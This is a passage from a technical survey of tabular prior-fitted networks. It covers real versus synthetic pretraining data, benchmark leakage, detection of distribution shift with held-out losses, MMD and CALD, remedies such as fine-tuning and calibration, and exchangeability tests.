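The resulting model, Real-TabPFN, had a mean normalised AUC of 0.976, up from 0.954, on 29 other tables with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. This scale sets the worst method on each table to 0 and the best to 1, so the gain in ordinary AUC is smaller. For example, if the methods ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 on a table, a normalised gain of 0.022 would be a gain of 0.0022 in ordinary AUC.

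The choice of real tables mattered a lot. The OpenML tables alone gave a gain of 0.019, and the Kaggle tables alone gave 0.015. A set of 658 tables from GitTables, a collection of files from GitHub, helped less. About 97,000 tables from CommonCrawl, a copy of much of the web, made the network worse, even after filtering. Garg and colleagues blame the small size of the web tables, which averaged about 100 rows and seven columns.

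Table size may also explain part of the gain from the good tables. The improvement grew as the number of rows per table rose from 2,048 to 20,000. The paper reports that TabPFN v2's synthetic pretraining used a context size of 2,048, so the new training introduced larger tables as well as real data. Continuing the pretraining on synthetic tables of 20,000 rows would separate the two effects, but the paper's comparisons don't include such a run.

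### Every column as a label

Ma, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *TabDPT*, replaced synthetic data altogether. They collected 123 tables from OpenML, with 32 million rows in total. Training a network to predict only the official label of so few tables soon leads to overfitting, they argue, so they create a new task at every step:

1. Pick a table, and choose at random between classification and regression.
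2. Pick a random column as the label. For classification, sort its values into classes.
3. Draw a set of rows that are close to one another in the other columns, and split them at random into context and query.
4. Shuffle the other columns and drop some of them.

In a table with 20 columns, any column can be the label and any subset of the other 19 can be the features, which gives $20 \times 2^{19}$, or about 10 million, tasks. These tasks overlap heavily, and many are problems nobody would pose, such as predicting a patient's age from the diagnosis. The method therefore moves the prior towards how columns in public tables depend on one another, and only partly towards the predictions people want.

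For each query row in a new table, TabDPT retrieves the closest rows as context, much like Nagler's remedy for long tables. It was trained on such local contexts, so they are not a new kind of input for the model.

Ma and colleagues report that, on 107 tables from two public suites (CC18 for classification and CTR23 for regression), TabDPT matched or beat models tuned separately for each table. They also found that training on real data was faster and gave better accuracy on new tables than training on data from the openly available synthetic generators. That comparison could not include TabPFN v2's generator, which Hollmann and colleagues had not released, and it predates TabICLv2's much stronger open generator. It shows that 123 real tables were better training data than the output of the open generators of the time, but not how they compare with the best synthetic data now.

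### Half real, half synthetic

Mixed training is the recipe that the formula for $p_{\text{mix}}$ describes. Grabocka (2026), in *FTFM*, used it for a classification model with a new architecture that summarises a table by one vector per row and one per column. The synthetic tables came from TabICLv2's generator and the real ones from TabDPT's collection, again with a random column as the label. Pretraining had three stages, each of which started from the weights of the one before:

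| Stage | Data | Context or table rows | Columns | Mean error on TabArena Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | synthetic only | 1,024 | 1–100 | 0.1692 |
| B | half real, half synthetic | 256–16,384 | 4–128 | 0.1620 |
| C | half real, half synthetic | 256–32,768 | 4–128 | 0.1614 |

TabArena Lite is a reduced version of the benchmark, and here it contains 38 classification tables. The error is one minus the AUC for tables with two classes and the log loss for tables with more than two.

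The final network had a lower error than the stage A network on 30 of the 38 tables. But the real tables were introduced together with much longer tables and 330,000 further updates, and Grabocka credits the improvement in stage B to both the larger tables and the real data. Like the Real-TabPFN paper, Grabocka reports no run with equally long synthetic tables.

Training on the mixture did little harm to the network's predictions on tables from the stage A generator. On 2,000 new tables from that generator, the log loss rose from 0.2866 to 0.2878 nats.

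### Leakage between pretraining and benchmarks

A network that has seen a benchmark table in pretraining may have learned that table's rule, or even individual labels, so its score on that table is poor evidence of how it will do on new ones. This leakage happens easily because training collections and benchmarks draw on the same repositories. *TabGift* (2026) describes a generator of artificial tables trained on 72 real tables from CC18 and CTR23, the suites on which Ma and colleagues tested TabDPT. Anyone who pretrained a PFN on that generator's output could no longer treat those 72 tables as unseen.

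Garg and colleagues took thorough precautions against overlap between their training and test tables. All the training tables had more than 10,000 rows, and none of the test tables did. They also compared the tables' identifiers, names, shapes and column names, computed hashes (short fingerprints) of rows and columns to find copies, and read the descriptions to find tables from the same source.

Such a check protects only the benchmark it was made for. To test FTFM on TabArena and on BeyondArena, the benchmark from *Beyond IID*, Grabocka had to remove 15 of the 123 tables that TabDPT was trained on.

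*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* includes an independent audit. It compares the review's 21 datasets with the published training lists of Real-TabPFN and TabDPT, and finds three overlaps:

| Dataset | Model that trained on it | Version in the training collection |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | TabDPT | reduced to 16,714 rows |
| Taiwan Credit Card | TabDPT | reduced to 13,272 rows |
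| Vehicle Loan | Real-TabPFN | complete |

The first two datasets are also in TabArena. Ma and colleagues put TabDPT third on TabArena's leaderboard in January 2026, but at least two of the tables used for that ranking were not new to the network.

Overlap between pretraining and evaluation data gave no visible advantage in the credit review. TabDPT's mean rank among 33 methods was 13.0 on its two overlapping datasets and 12.5 on the other twelve classification datasets. Without the two overlapping datasets, it would drop from sixth to seventh place in average AUC. On Vehicle Loan, Real-TabPFN scored 0.6277 and the original TabPFN v2 scored 0.6279. Three overlaps are too few to rule out a benefit. TabDPT also rarely had the true label as its target in pretraining, so its results are weak evidence about leakage in models that train on the official labels.

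Some of the reported gains are better supported than others. Real-TabPFN improved on the 29 tables with its own strict filter applied, but the improvement did not carry over to credit data. On the 13 credit datasets without overlap, its AUC was 0.0002 lower than TabPFN v2's on average, with differences on individual datasets ranging from −0.0017 to +0.0013. FTFM was pretrained on a cleaned collection, so direct leakage probably doesn't explain its gains, but it is still unclear how much the real tables contributed. For TabDPT's results on CC18 and CTR23, Ma and colleagues had also checked the pretraining collection against those suites.

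Models trained on synthetic data avoid direct leakage, but as the credit review points out, their designers can still fit a prior to a benchmark by keeping whatever raises the score. This usually leaks much less information about the benchmark than training on its tables does. For example, choosing which of six generators to include conveys at most six bits.

### The alternative of a better synthetic prior

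Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *MITRA*, measured how well networks trained on one synthetic prior predict data from another. Their candidates were structural causal models and five generators based on decision trees. For most of the tree generators, they fitted a tree model to random data, drew new feature rows and labelled them with the fitted model. They then pretrained a separate network on each prior. Three of the six networks had these AUCs:

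| Pretraining prior | On causal-model tables | On extra-tree tables | On real tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal models | 0.830 | 0.751 | 0.857 |
| Extra trees (ensembles with random split points) | 0.805 | 0.871 | 0.847 |
| Random forests with randomly drawn splits | 0.814 | 0.839 | 0.849 |

The network trained on causal models scored 0.120 lower on extra-tree tables than the network trained on extra-tree tables. This difference directly measures how much a gap in the prior lowers the score. On tables from causal models, the network trained on extra-tree tables scored only 0.025 lower than the one trained on causal models.

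Zhang and colleagues conclude that a prior is worth adding to a mixture if a network trained on it alone does well on real tables, and if its data are hard to predict both for that network and for networks trained on the other priors. A generator of pure noise would meet the last two criteria. The gap between a network trained on other priors and one trained on the same prior, such as the 0.120 above, is a better measure of missing coverage, because noise affects both networks equally.

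Their model, Mitra, combines causal models with several tree generators. With ensembling and further training on each test table, it reached a mean AUC of 0.905 across three benchmarks, compared with 0.901 for TabPFN v2 with ensembling. Part of this lead could come from how Zhang and colleagues chose the priors, because they used one of the three benchmarks, TabRepo, to judge each prior's performance on real tables.

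A broader mixture did not make Mitra reliable elsewhere. In the credit review, it had the worst average rank of 27 methods at predicting the share of a loan lost after a default, and it ranked no higher than 17th on any of the seven datasets. It also had the largest losses on two of the three shifted datasets that Loza and colleagues tested. Architecture and preprocessing may have contributed to both results.

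Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Prior*, varied the prior alone. They trained the small nanoTabPFN on 40,000 datasets from each of several generators, with the same architecture, optimiser and budget every time. Their own generator, O'PRIOR, has parts that can be switched on separately. One part combines different kinds of mechanism within a single task, so that a tree might produce one column and a smooth function another. The "realism" part adds skewed columns, outliers, label noise and missing values. The "shift" part makes the query rows differ from the context. The average AUCs on 21 TabArena tables and 31 CC18 tables were:

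| Prior | TabArena | CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| First TabPFN | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| O'PRIOR, basic mechanisms | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| O'PRIOR, combined mechanisms | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| O'PRIOR, basic mechanisms and strong realism | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| O'PRIOR, basic mechanisms and shift | 0.801 | 0.781 |
| O'PRIOR, everything, from easy to hard | 0.819 | 0.825 |

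These differences are far larger than any gain reported for real data, but they reflect both coverage and how quickly a small network learns from each prior. The small network trained on the first TabPFN's prior was barely better than chance on CC18, while the released TabPFN, which trained on about 230 times as many datasets from that prior, was a useful classifier. The ranking could therefore change with full-scale training. The complete version of O'PRIOR did slightly worse than some of its parts, which Bouadi and colleagues attribute to the small budget.

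*From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) measures how well each existing model's synthetic pretraining data represent the region around a benchmark task. It finds that models with better local coverage generally do better relative to the others. The paper notes that a causal claim would require holding the architecture and training fixed. Bouadi and colleagues held both fixed, though only for a very small model.

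Prior Labs pretrained TabPFN-3 entirely on synthetic tables, and reported in May 2026 that a single forward pass outperformed every other model on TabArena, including tuned ensembles. A commercial version, which the company says also uses no real data, spends more computation on each table and led all models from other developers by more than 200 Elo points. Elo ratings are based on pairwise comparisons, and a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 76% of them. On the largest tables, with 10,000 to 100,000 rows, the lead was 420 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 92%.

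### Which models lead TabArena

Later models have overtaken the basic TabPFN-3 in classification. In October 2026, Grabocka compared five models on TabArena's 38 classification tables under the full protocol:

| Model | Parameters | Mean error | Mean rank among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 1.64 billion | 0.1607 | 1.79 |
| FTFM | 122 million | 0.1632 | 2.74 |
| EXAONE Tabular | 21 million | 0.1625 | 2.76 |
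| TabPFN-3 | 53 million | 0.1664 | 3.66 |
| TabICLv2 | 28 million | 0.1674 | 4.05 |

Google's TabFM, the leader, was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets from causal models, according to Loza and colleagues. Google has released no technical report on it, so its training data are less well documented than those of TabPFN-3. FTFM, which used real tables, is clearly ahead of TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, which did not. But EXAONE Tabular matches FTFM with a sixth of the parameters. TabFM is more than 13 times as large as FTFM, and part of its lead also comes from how it averages several passes. When Grabocka ran each model once on the same standardised table, the difference between TabFM and FTFM was no longer statistically significant.

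The comparison covers only classification and leaves out TabPFN-3.5, which Prior Labs ranks first, but it shows that a model can reach the top of the benchmark without training on real tables. In the credit review, the three best models on both tasks, TabPFN-3, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5, were also trained only on synthetic data.

### Average accuracy and unfamiliar tables

Pretraining on real tables probably raises average accuracy a little on benchmarks of public data. Real-TabPFN and FTFM both improved after training on real tables, and careful filtering makes leakage an unlikely cause. Both also switched to longer tables, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the real data. The same effort might achieve more if it went into a better synthetic generator, since Bouadi and colleagues found large differences between synthetic priors.

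There is much less evidence about tables unlike the public ones. The credit review includes seven private datasets, but lending is a common subject in public repositories, so these don't test performance in an unfamiliar field. If anything, Real-TabPFN's lack of improvement there is more discouraging, because its training collection included loan data.

BeyondArena's splits by time and by group offer another partial test. The closest thing to a control for FTFM is TabICLv2, which shares its synthetic generator but did not train on real tables. Grabocka reports these Elo ratings:

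| Type of table | Number | FTFM | TabICLv2 | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 77 | 1361 | 1273 | 1341 | 1202 |
| Query from new groups | 11 | 1206 | 1097 | 1055 | 1215 |
| Query from later periods | 10 | 866 | 755 | 1051 | 1145 |
| Categories with many values | 21 | 930 | 937 | 1068 | 1179 |

FTFM's lead over TabICLv2 is about as large on new groups and later periods as on random splits, but it disappears on tables whose categorical columns have many values. The lead can't be attributed to pretraining on real data, because FTFM also has a different architecture and more than four times as many parameters. FTFM is 159 points ahead of CatBoost on random splits but 279 points behind it on later periods.

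Grabocka attributes the weak results to the lack of temporal, grouped and many-valued data in the prior. Real tables could have supplied some of this, but the training procedure removes it by drawing rows uniformly at random before splitting them into context and query. If a table has ten years of records, the context and the query both span all ten years. A designer could instead put the latest years, or all the records from certain hospitals, into the query, so that the network trains on real examples of distribution shift.

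An experiment to test whether real data help on unfamiliar tables should change only the pretraining data. Researchers could pretrain the same architecture for the same number of updates, once on synthetic tables alone and once with half of them replaced by real tables of the same sizes, and repeat each run with several seeds. They could vary how unfamiliar the test tables are by leaving one field at a time, such as medicine, out of the real pretraining tables and testing both networks on that field. Tables from organisations that have never published their data would make a stricter test.

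The mixed network should keep much of its advantage on the left-out field if it learns something that most real tables share, but the advantage should shrink or turn negative if real data only move the prior towards the collected tables. The effect may be small, so the test would need many tables. If the true gain were 0.002 in AUC and the gains on individual tables had a standard deviation of 0.01, the test would need about 200 tables for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

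## Detecting that a dataset lies outside the prior, and what can be done then

A PFN's user needs to know whether to trust its predictions for a particular table. The prior behind TabPFN is a long program with no formula for the probability of a dataset, so nobody can directly calculate how unlikely a given table is. The available checks measure related quantities instead.

### Held-out log loss

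The simplest check compares the PFN with a conventional model on labelled rows the user already has. With 2,500 such rows, the user could give the PFN 2,000 as context, tune a model such as CatBoost on the same 2,000, and compute each model's average log loss on the other 500. If the conventional model's loss is clearly lower, the table contains a pattern that the PFN missed.

Both models predict the same labels, so much of the noise cancels in the difference. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 nats across rows, its average over 500 rows has a standard error of 0.018, and a gap of 0.05 nats is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 held-out rows, the standard error would be 0.057, and chance could easily produce the same gap.

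The baseline matters because a high loss may only mean that the labels are noisy. Without a baseline, the user can still compare the network's loss with the loss its own probabilities imply. A network that gives 90% to one of two classes on every row should have a loss of 0.33 nats. If it is right only 75% of the time, its loss is 0.65 nats, so it is overconfident. But this comparison does not detect a missed pattern. When the first TabPFN predicted close to 50% on classes that alternated along a feature, its actual and implied losses were both close to 0.69 nats, so the failure would have shown up only in a comparison with a model that found the alternation.

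When the network does worse than the baseline, the cause could be a task missing from the prior, an unfamiliar table size or poor training on a rare kind of dataset, and the gap alone does not show which. Matching the baseline is only limited evidence that the prior covers the dataset, because the baseline may miss the same pattern. Some errors also barely change log loss. The biased treatment effect in the earlier example raised it by only 0.00125 nats per row.

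The biggest limitation of this check is that it cannot detect a later shift, because randomly held-out rows follow the same distribution as the context. It can only detect a poor fit to that distribution. Users who expect data from new years or new hospitals can get a better test by holding out the latest year or an entire hospital, although the next shift may not resemble the one they tested.

### Measuring the distance from simulated data

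A more direct approach is to compare the real dataset with datasets from the generator. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues developed such a test for networks that estimate the parameters of a scientific simulator (*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, 2024). "Amortized" means that after one compute-heavy round of training, each later inference takes little compute, as with a PFN. They call a mismatch between the simulator and reality a simulation gap.

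Their system has two parts. A summary network compresses each dataset into a short vector, and an inference network turns that vector into a posterior for the parameters. The test works as follows:

1. Train both networks on simulated datasets, with an added penalty that pushes the summary vectors towards a standard normal distribution.
2. Simulate many new datasets, for example 1,000, and compute their summary vectors as a reference set.
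3. Compute the summary vectors of the observed datasets and measure their distance from the reference set.
4. Repeatedly simulate as many datasets as were observed and measure their distances in the same way. The threshold is the distance that only 5% of these simulated groups exceed.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For simulated vectors $z, z'$ and observed vectors $o, o'$, its square is

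$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(o,o')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,o)]$$

where $k$ is a similarity score that is high for nearby vectors and close to zero for distant ones. If both sets have the same distribution, the terms cancel. If the observed vectors are far from all the simulated ones, the last term is close to zero and the distance is large.

Schmitt and colleagues first tried the test on a simple problem, estimating the two coordinates of a mean from 100 observations. When the network summarized the observations in two numbers, the test detected a wrong prior for the mean but missed contamination by other data and a wrong amount of scatter. With four numbers, it detected all three. The network can estimate the mean from the average of the observations, which takes only two numbers to record, so it can discard information about scatter.

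When the scatter or noise was wrong, the network with the four-number summary made larger errors in the posterior mean than the network with the two-number summary. But the shorter summary leaves out the scatter, so it cannot trigger a warning when the model assumes the wrong variance. If the true variance is 4 and the model assumes 1, exact inference under the model gives intervals about half as wide as they should be.

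In a model of human reaction times, the researchers replaced 10% of the observations with very fast guesses, very slow responses or both. They compared the network's posterior with an MCMC posterior for the same, now wrong, model:

| Data | Distance between network and MCMC posteriors | Distance from simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
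| Both | 1.90 | 2.33 |

The two distances rank the four cases in the same order. Because the MCMC reference also uses the wrong model, the middle column measures only approximation error. The experiment gives direct evidence that approximation error can grow sharply outside the training distribution, and that a user could be warned of this without running MCMC.

The distance is a less reliable measure of the error's size. In another experiment, networks learned to infer handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4. For a network that also received the digit's identity, extreme styles raised the distance only from 0.026 to 0.165, while the unseen digit 5 raised it to 2.576. But the errors in the inferred style were similar, at 0.90 for extreme styles and 1.05 for the digit 5, compared with 0.12 on familiar images.

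The test also has limited power with only one observed dataset. Given one simulated COVID-19 outbreak, it had a 63% chance of detecting that the model lacked a stage in which people carry the virus, and a 79% chance of detecting that it lacked a model of how cases are reported. Given five outbreaks, it detected both almost every time. The real German data from March and April 2020 passed the test, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that their model was well specified for that period. But with a single outbreak, as in the German data, the test would miss the absent carrier stage 37% of the time.

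Users of a closed PFN cannot run this test, because they lack the generator that supplies the reference set and cannot control training, as the first step requires. The penalty in that step is optional, since Kühmichel and colleagues note that BayesFlow can apply any outlier score to the summary vectors. A researcher could therefore try a version of the test on TabICLv2, whose generator is open, but would first have to construct a summary vector for a whole table. The test might have little power there, because a prior for tables produces such varied datasets that an unusual table could still lie among them, and because the user normally has only one table to test.

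### CALD

CALD, Nguyen and colleagues' alarm for harmful shifts, requires access to the network's weights but not its generator. It tests whether a batch of unlabelled query rows differs from familiar data in a way that could make the predictions worse. The test involves training the decoder, the network's last layers, which turn internal vectors into class probabilities.

The user sets aside some labelled rows from the same source as the context. These are the anchor rows, and they stay the same throughout. The procedure is then:

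1. Draw a batch of familiar rows and record the class that the network predicts for each.
2. Train only the decoder for a few steps, to predict the true labels of the anchor rows and to contradict its recorded predictions on the batch.
3. Record the log loss on the anchor rows, then restore the original weights.
4. Repeat the first three steps with $K$ different familiar batches.
5. Do the same with the new batch, and raise an alarm if its anchor loss is unusually low compared with the $K$ recorded losses.

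For a batch row with recorded prediction $\hat{y}$ among $C$ classes, the loss that rewards contradiction is

$$\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \neq \hat{y}} -\log q_\theta(c \mid x, D)$$

which is low when the network spreads its probability over the other classes.

A low loss is the warning sign because, when the batch lies away from the anchor rows in the network's internal space, the decoder can change its predictions there and still fit the anchor rows. If the batch resembles the anchor rows, the two training goals conflict, since contradicting a correct prediction for one patient also spoils the prediction for a similar anchor patient.

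The effect of one small training step shows the conflict. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the anchor loss, $g_e$ the gradient of the contradiction loss, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The anchor loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\left(\lVert g_a\rVert^2 + \langle g_a, g_e\rangle\right)$$

If $\lVert g_a\rVert^2$ is 1 and the inner product of the gradients is −0.6, the anchor loss falls by only $0.4\eta$, compared with $\eta$ if the gradients are perpendicular.

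### The false-alarm guarantee

If the alarm threshold is the $\alpha$-quantile of the recorded losses, the probability of a false alarm is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{1}{K+1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $K = 50$, the bound on the probability of a false alarm is 0.070. The proof needs only symmetry: if the new batch comes from the familiar distribution, its anchor loss is equally likely to take any rank among the 51 losses. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues prove, the alarm sounds when the new loss is below the third-lowest recorded loss, which has probability 3/51, or 5.9%. At that rate, a hospital testing one batch a week would expect about three false alarms a year. Nguyen and colleagues also claim a tighter bound of $\alpha$ in their appendix, but they miscount the ranks by one.

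The guarantee requires the user to fix all settings in advance and draw fresh batches. The familiar batches need no labels, but 50 separate batches of 128 rows, the size Nguyen and colleagues used, take 6,400 rows. Reusing rows from a smaller pool breaks the symmetry the proof relies on.

The main experiments don't meet the first requirement, because the researchers chose the learning rate for each dataset using data they knew to be shifted. They report that a single fixed rate gives similar detection on average, with false-alarm rates close to the bound.

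### Results on 14 datasets

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2. Seven of the datasets were ordinary tables, and in the other seven the columns were embeddings of images or text. The researchers called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which put seven datasets in each group. They also tested 15 simpler alarms. Averaging their results over each group gives:

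| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICLv2 | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN-2.5 | 77% | 47% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, based on gradients | 76% | 64% |
| MMD between familiar and new rows | 94% | 17% |

With TabICLv2, CALD missed few harmful shifts. Its lowest detection rate was 71%, on UCI Heart Disease. With TabPFN-2.5, CALD raised an alarm in only 19% of runs on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, and 46% on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that TabPFN-2.5's decoder, about a tenth the size of TabICLv2's, is too small to separate such group-level shifts from familiar data.

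They conclude that CALD offers the best trade-off between missed harm and needless alarms. The averages support this only for TabICLv2, and even there CALD's advantage over the simplest alternative depends on one dataset. That alternative, the highest class probability, measures only how confident the network is, yet it detected harmful shifts equally well. CALD's lead on benign shifts comes from Adult Income, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift. Without that dataset, CALD with TabICLv2 raised no alarm on 50% of benign shifts, compared with 52% for the highest class probability.

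The needless alarms occur because CALD responds to changes anywhere in the feature distribution, while accuracy depends only on how many rows fall where the network makes mistakes. If the query contains many more patients of a kind that the network classifies well, the batch looks unfamiliar even though accuracy improves. An alarm that uses only features cannot completely distinguish such shifts from those that reduce accuracy.

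The paper's main theorem is that the expected anchor loss is lower on shifted batches if the batches' internal vectors are nearly perpendicular to those of the anchor rows. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it. The false-alarm bound does not depend on the theorem, but there is no proof that the method will detect real shifts in practice.

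They also measured the conflict between the gradients directly. It was stronger for familiar batches on nine of the ten benchmarks, as the method assumes. The difference was weakest or reversed on CIFAR-10 and UCI Heart Disease, where familiar and shifted batches had almost the same anchor losses. That measurement used a fixed learning rate, but the main results used a rate chosen for each dataset, and there CALD detected the CIFAR shift at least 99% of the time. The choice of rate may therefore matter more than the averages suggest.

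### Shift from the context is not distance from the prior

CALD compares query rows with familiar rows, not with the pretraining data. If the context and the query both come from a task missing from the prior, such as the squared feature under a prior of straight lines, the network predicts badly on every batch. But the new batch resembles the recorded ones, so CALD raises an alarm no more often than its false-alarm rate. It can also raise an alarm on a table that the prior covers well, because the new patients are older.

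The method also fails to detect concept shift if the distribution of the features stays the same, as in the earlier blood-test example. Nguyen and colleagues list concept shift and pure label shift as outside its scope.

The held-out comparison can reveal that the network fits the context's distribution badly, and CALD can reveal that new rows no longer follow that distribution, so the two complement each other. Neither measures how far the dataset lies from the prior. This matters little to a user who only wants good predictions, but a lot to a researcher who wants to know why predictions fail.

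### What each response can fix

A user who finds a problem can choose between several responses, which correct different errors:

| Response | Error it can correct | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the table | Patterns that the prior left out or made too rare | Enough labelled rows |
| Learned error model | Noise or distortion missing from a simulator | The simulator, hundreds of unlabelled observations and an assumed form of error |
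| Calibration on real observations | Errors of unknown form in the new setting | Labelled observations from that setting |
| Sampling methods | Approximation error only | A formula for the likelihood |

Earlier sections also describe remedies for specific problems, such as nearest-neighbour contexts for long tables, DistPFN for label shift and Drift-Resilient TabPFN for gradual change over time.

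Fine-tuning repeats the pretraining loop on random splits of the user's own labelled rows. This can teach the network a pattern its prior lacked, but not a shift that appears only in later rows. A table of 300 rows is also little data for adjusting millions of weights, so the user should repeat the held-out comparison afterwards on rows not used in fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on real data can fail when there are few observations. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2026) tested a network trained on simulations and then fine-tuned on 10 to 1,000 real observations with known parameters. The fine-tuned network's posteriors were often too narrow and missed the true values, especially with 10 or 50 observations. Ruhlmann and colleagues suspect that the part of the network that compresses the data still misrepresents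 real observations, because it learned from simulated ones.

### Learning the error or calibrating against it

One can keep the simulator and learn an error model that describes how real data differ from its output. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) assumes that each real observation equals a simulated one plus normally distributed noise of unknown size and correlation. The method first trains a network to imitate the simulator. It then fits the noise and the posterior together to make unlabelled real observations as probable as possible, and finally trains the posterior further on simulations with the fitted noise added.

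They used 100,000 simulations and 10,000 real observations in each of four tasks. The table shows the difference between actual and stated coverage, averaged over all interval levels. Zero is ideal, negative values mean overconfidence, and the lowest possible value is −0.5, which occurs when the intervals never contain the truth.

| Task | What was wrong | Ordinary network | With learned error model |
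|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | Dead cells missing from the data | −0.44 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic | Late reporting at weekends | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum | More measurement noise than assumed | −0.45 | 0.19 |
| Star spectra | Wrong prior for the stars | −0.29 | 0.01 |

The ordinary network was severely overconfident in all four tasks. The error model removed the overconfidence but made the pendulum intervals too wide. It applies the same remedy as Jeon and Van Roy's regression example, where a higher noise level made up for an omitted feature, except that here the data determine the noise level.

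Performance was stable with more than 100 real observations, but coverage was poor with very few. The result also depends on the assumed form of the error. If an instrument always reads 2 units too high, modelling the error as noise centred on zero can widen the posterior but cannot correct the shift. O'Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that bias can remain when the assumed form doesn't fit, and suggest constant offsets as one extension.

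Calibration on real observations requires no assumption about the form of the error, but it does require observations whose true parameters are known. Ruhlmann and colleagues train two maps on such observations. The first turns a real observation into one that resembles the simulator's output, and the simulation-trained network takes this as its input. The second moves the resulting parameter samples towards the true values. Both maps start from a reasonable guess, so they need less data than a network that learns the whole posterior from real observations.

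The researchers tested this method on two synthetic problems and two physical devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel. It generally did better than fine-tuning and than training on the real observations alone. On the physical devices, its advantage was clearest when there were few real observations. All the methods improved with more real observations.

For a table, the equivalent is a set of labelled rows from the new hospital or the new year. The user can add them to the context or use them to adjust the predicted probabilities. A small set can correct only large errors. With 100 patients, an observed illness rate of 30% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so the user would notice if the network predicted 60% on average. TabPFN-3's average bias on credit data is only 1.42 points, and at a default rate of 22%, it would take about 3,400 loans for that bias to reach two standard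 errors.

### Returning to sampling

When the likelihood has a formula, a user can run MCMC on the suspicious datasets instead of relying on the network. Schmitt and colleagues suggest using the network for most datasets and slower methods for those that fail the test. As an example of the time this can save, they cite a project by von Krause and colleagues that used a network to analyse more than a million datasets, which would have taken years with MCMC.

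Sampling with MCMC removes the approximation error but does not correct a wrong model. In the reaction-time experiment, MCMC would eliminate the discrepancy of 2.66 caused by fast guesses, but the resulting posterior would still be computed as if those guesses were real decisions. A user who suspects that the model is wrong must also change it, for example by adding a small probability of guessing.

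A tabular PFN has no explicit likelihood on which a user could run MCMC, because computing the probability of a table would require summing over every graph, function and hidden variable that the generator might have drawn. A user can still run MCMC on a model with an explicit likelihood, such as a Gaussian process or a Bayesian regression, but that is inference under a different prior. In practice, users often fall back on the tuned baseline they already fitted for the held-out comparison.

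## Models whose prior nobody wrote down

Much of the analysis so far relies on access to the prior, which users of many current models do not have. TabPFN v2 has a prior, but outsiders cannot sample from it because Prior Labs has not released the generator. In slides from September 2025, Hollmann and colleagues describe the training data as "synthetic proprietary tabular data". TabDPT's recipe is public, but it trains on real tables, and exact inference under a prior containing only those tables would be useless on new ones. Nobody specified the rule TabDPT follows when it predicts well on new tables. A language model that learns from examples in its prompt is even further from having a written prior, because it learned from documents and its developer has usually trained it further to follow instructions.

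We can justify treating these models as PFNs with a hidden prior only if their predictions are coherent, meaning that they all follow from a single joint probability distribution. A theorem guarantees that a prior exists if they are coherent, but there may be none otherwise. Even when a prior exists, an outsider can learn about it only from the model's predictions on the datasets they try.

### De Finetti's theorem

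A sequence of observations is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on their order. De Finetti proved that if this holds for sequences of every length, the probabilities must have the form

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} \tilde p(y_i)\,\Pi(d\tilde p)$$

Here each $\tilde p$ is a task that generates independent observations, and $\Pi$ is the unique prior over such tasks. An exchangeable predictor's forecasts are therefore exact Bayesian predictions under $\Pi$, even if its designer had no prior in mind.

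A rule for predicting coin tosses might forecast heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses. The rule mentions no prior, but the probability it gives a sequence doesn't depend on the order of the tosses. For example, HHT, HTH and THH each have probability 1/12. The rule's implicit prior treats all biases of the coin as equally likely.

A rule that starts at 50% and then gives each toss a 70% chance of repeating the previous one assigns HHT a probability of 0.105 and HTH only 0.045. No prior over coins with a fixed bias produces these forecasts, because it would give both sequences the same probability, as each has two heads and one tail. The forecasts would be right, though, for a process in which each toss depends on the last. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) treats exchangeable sequences as a special case of a wider class that includes such processes,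 and points out that de Finetti's theorem applies to a transformer only if its output is exchangeable.

A network can ignore the order of its context rows, as the first TabPFN does, and still not be exchangeable. Suppose a network ignores the order of the coin tosses in its context, and forecasts heads with probability 0.5 at first, 0.8 after one head and 0.3 after one tail. It then gives HT a probability of 0.10 and TH a probability of 0.15, but exchangeability requires the two to be equal.

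### The martingale test

Researchers usually test a consequence of exchangeability, since nobody can check every reordering of a long sequence. Given the same data, an exchangeable predictor must make the same forecast for the next observation as for any later one:

$$P(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_{1:n}) = P(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

This is the martingale property. To compute the right-hand side, the tester samples the intervening observations from the model itself, adds them to the context, and averages the resulting forecasts over many repetitions. The sampled observations contain no new information, so the average forecast should match the original forecast.

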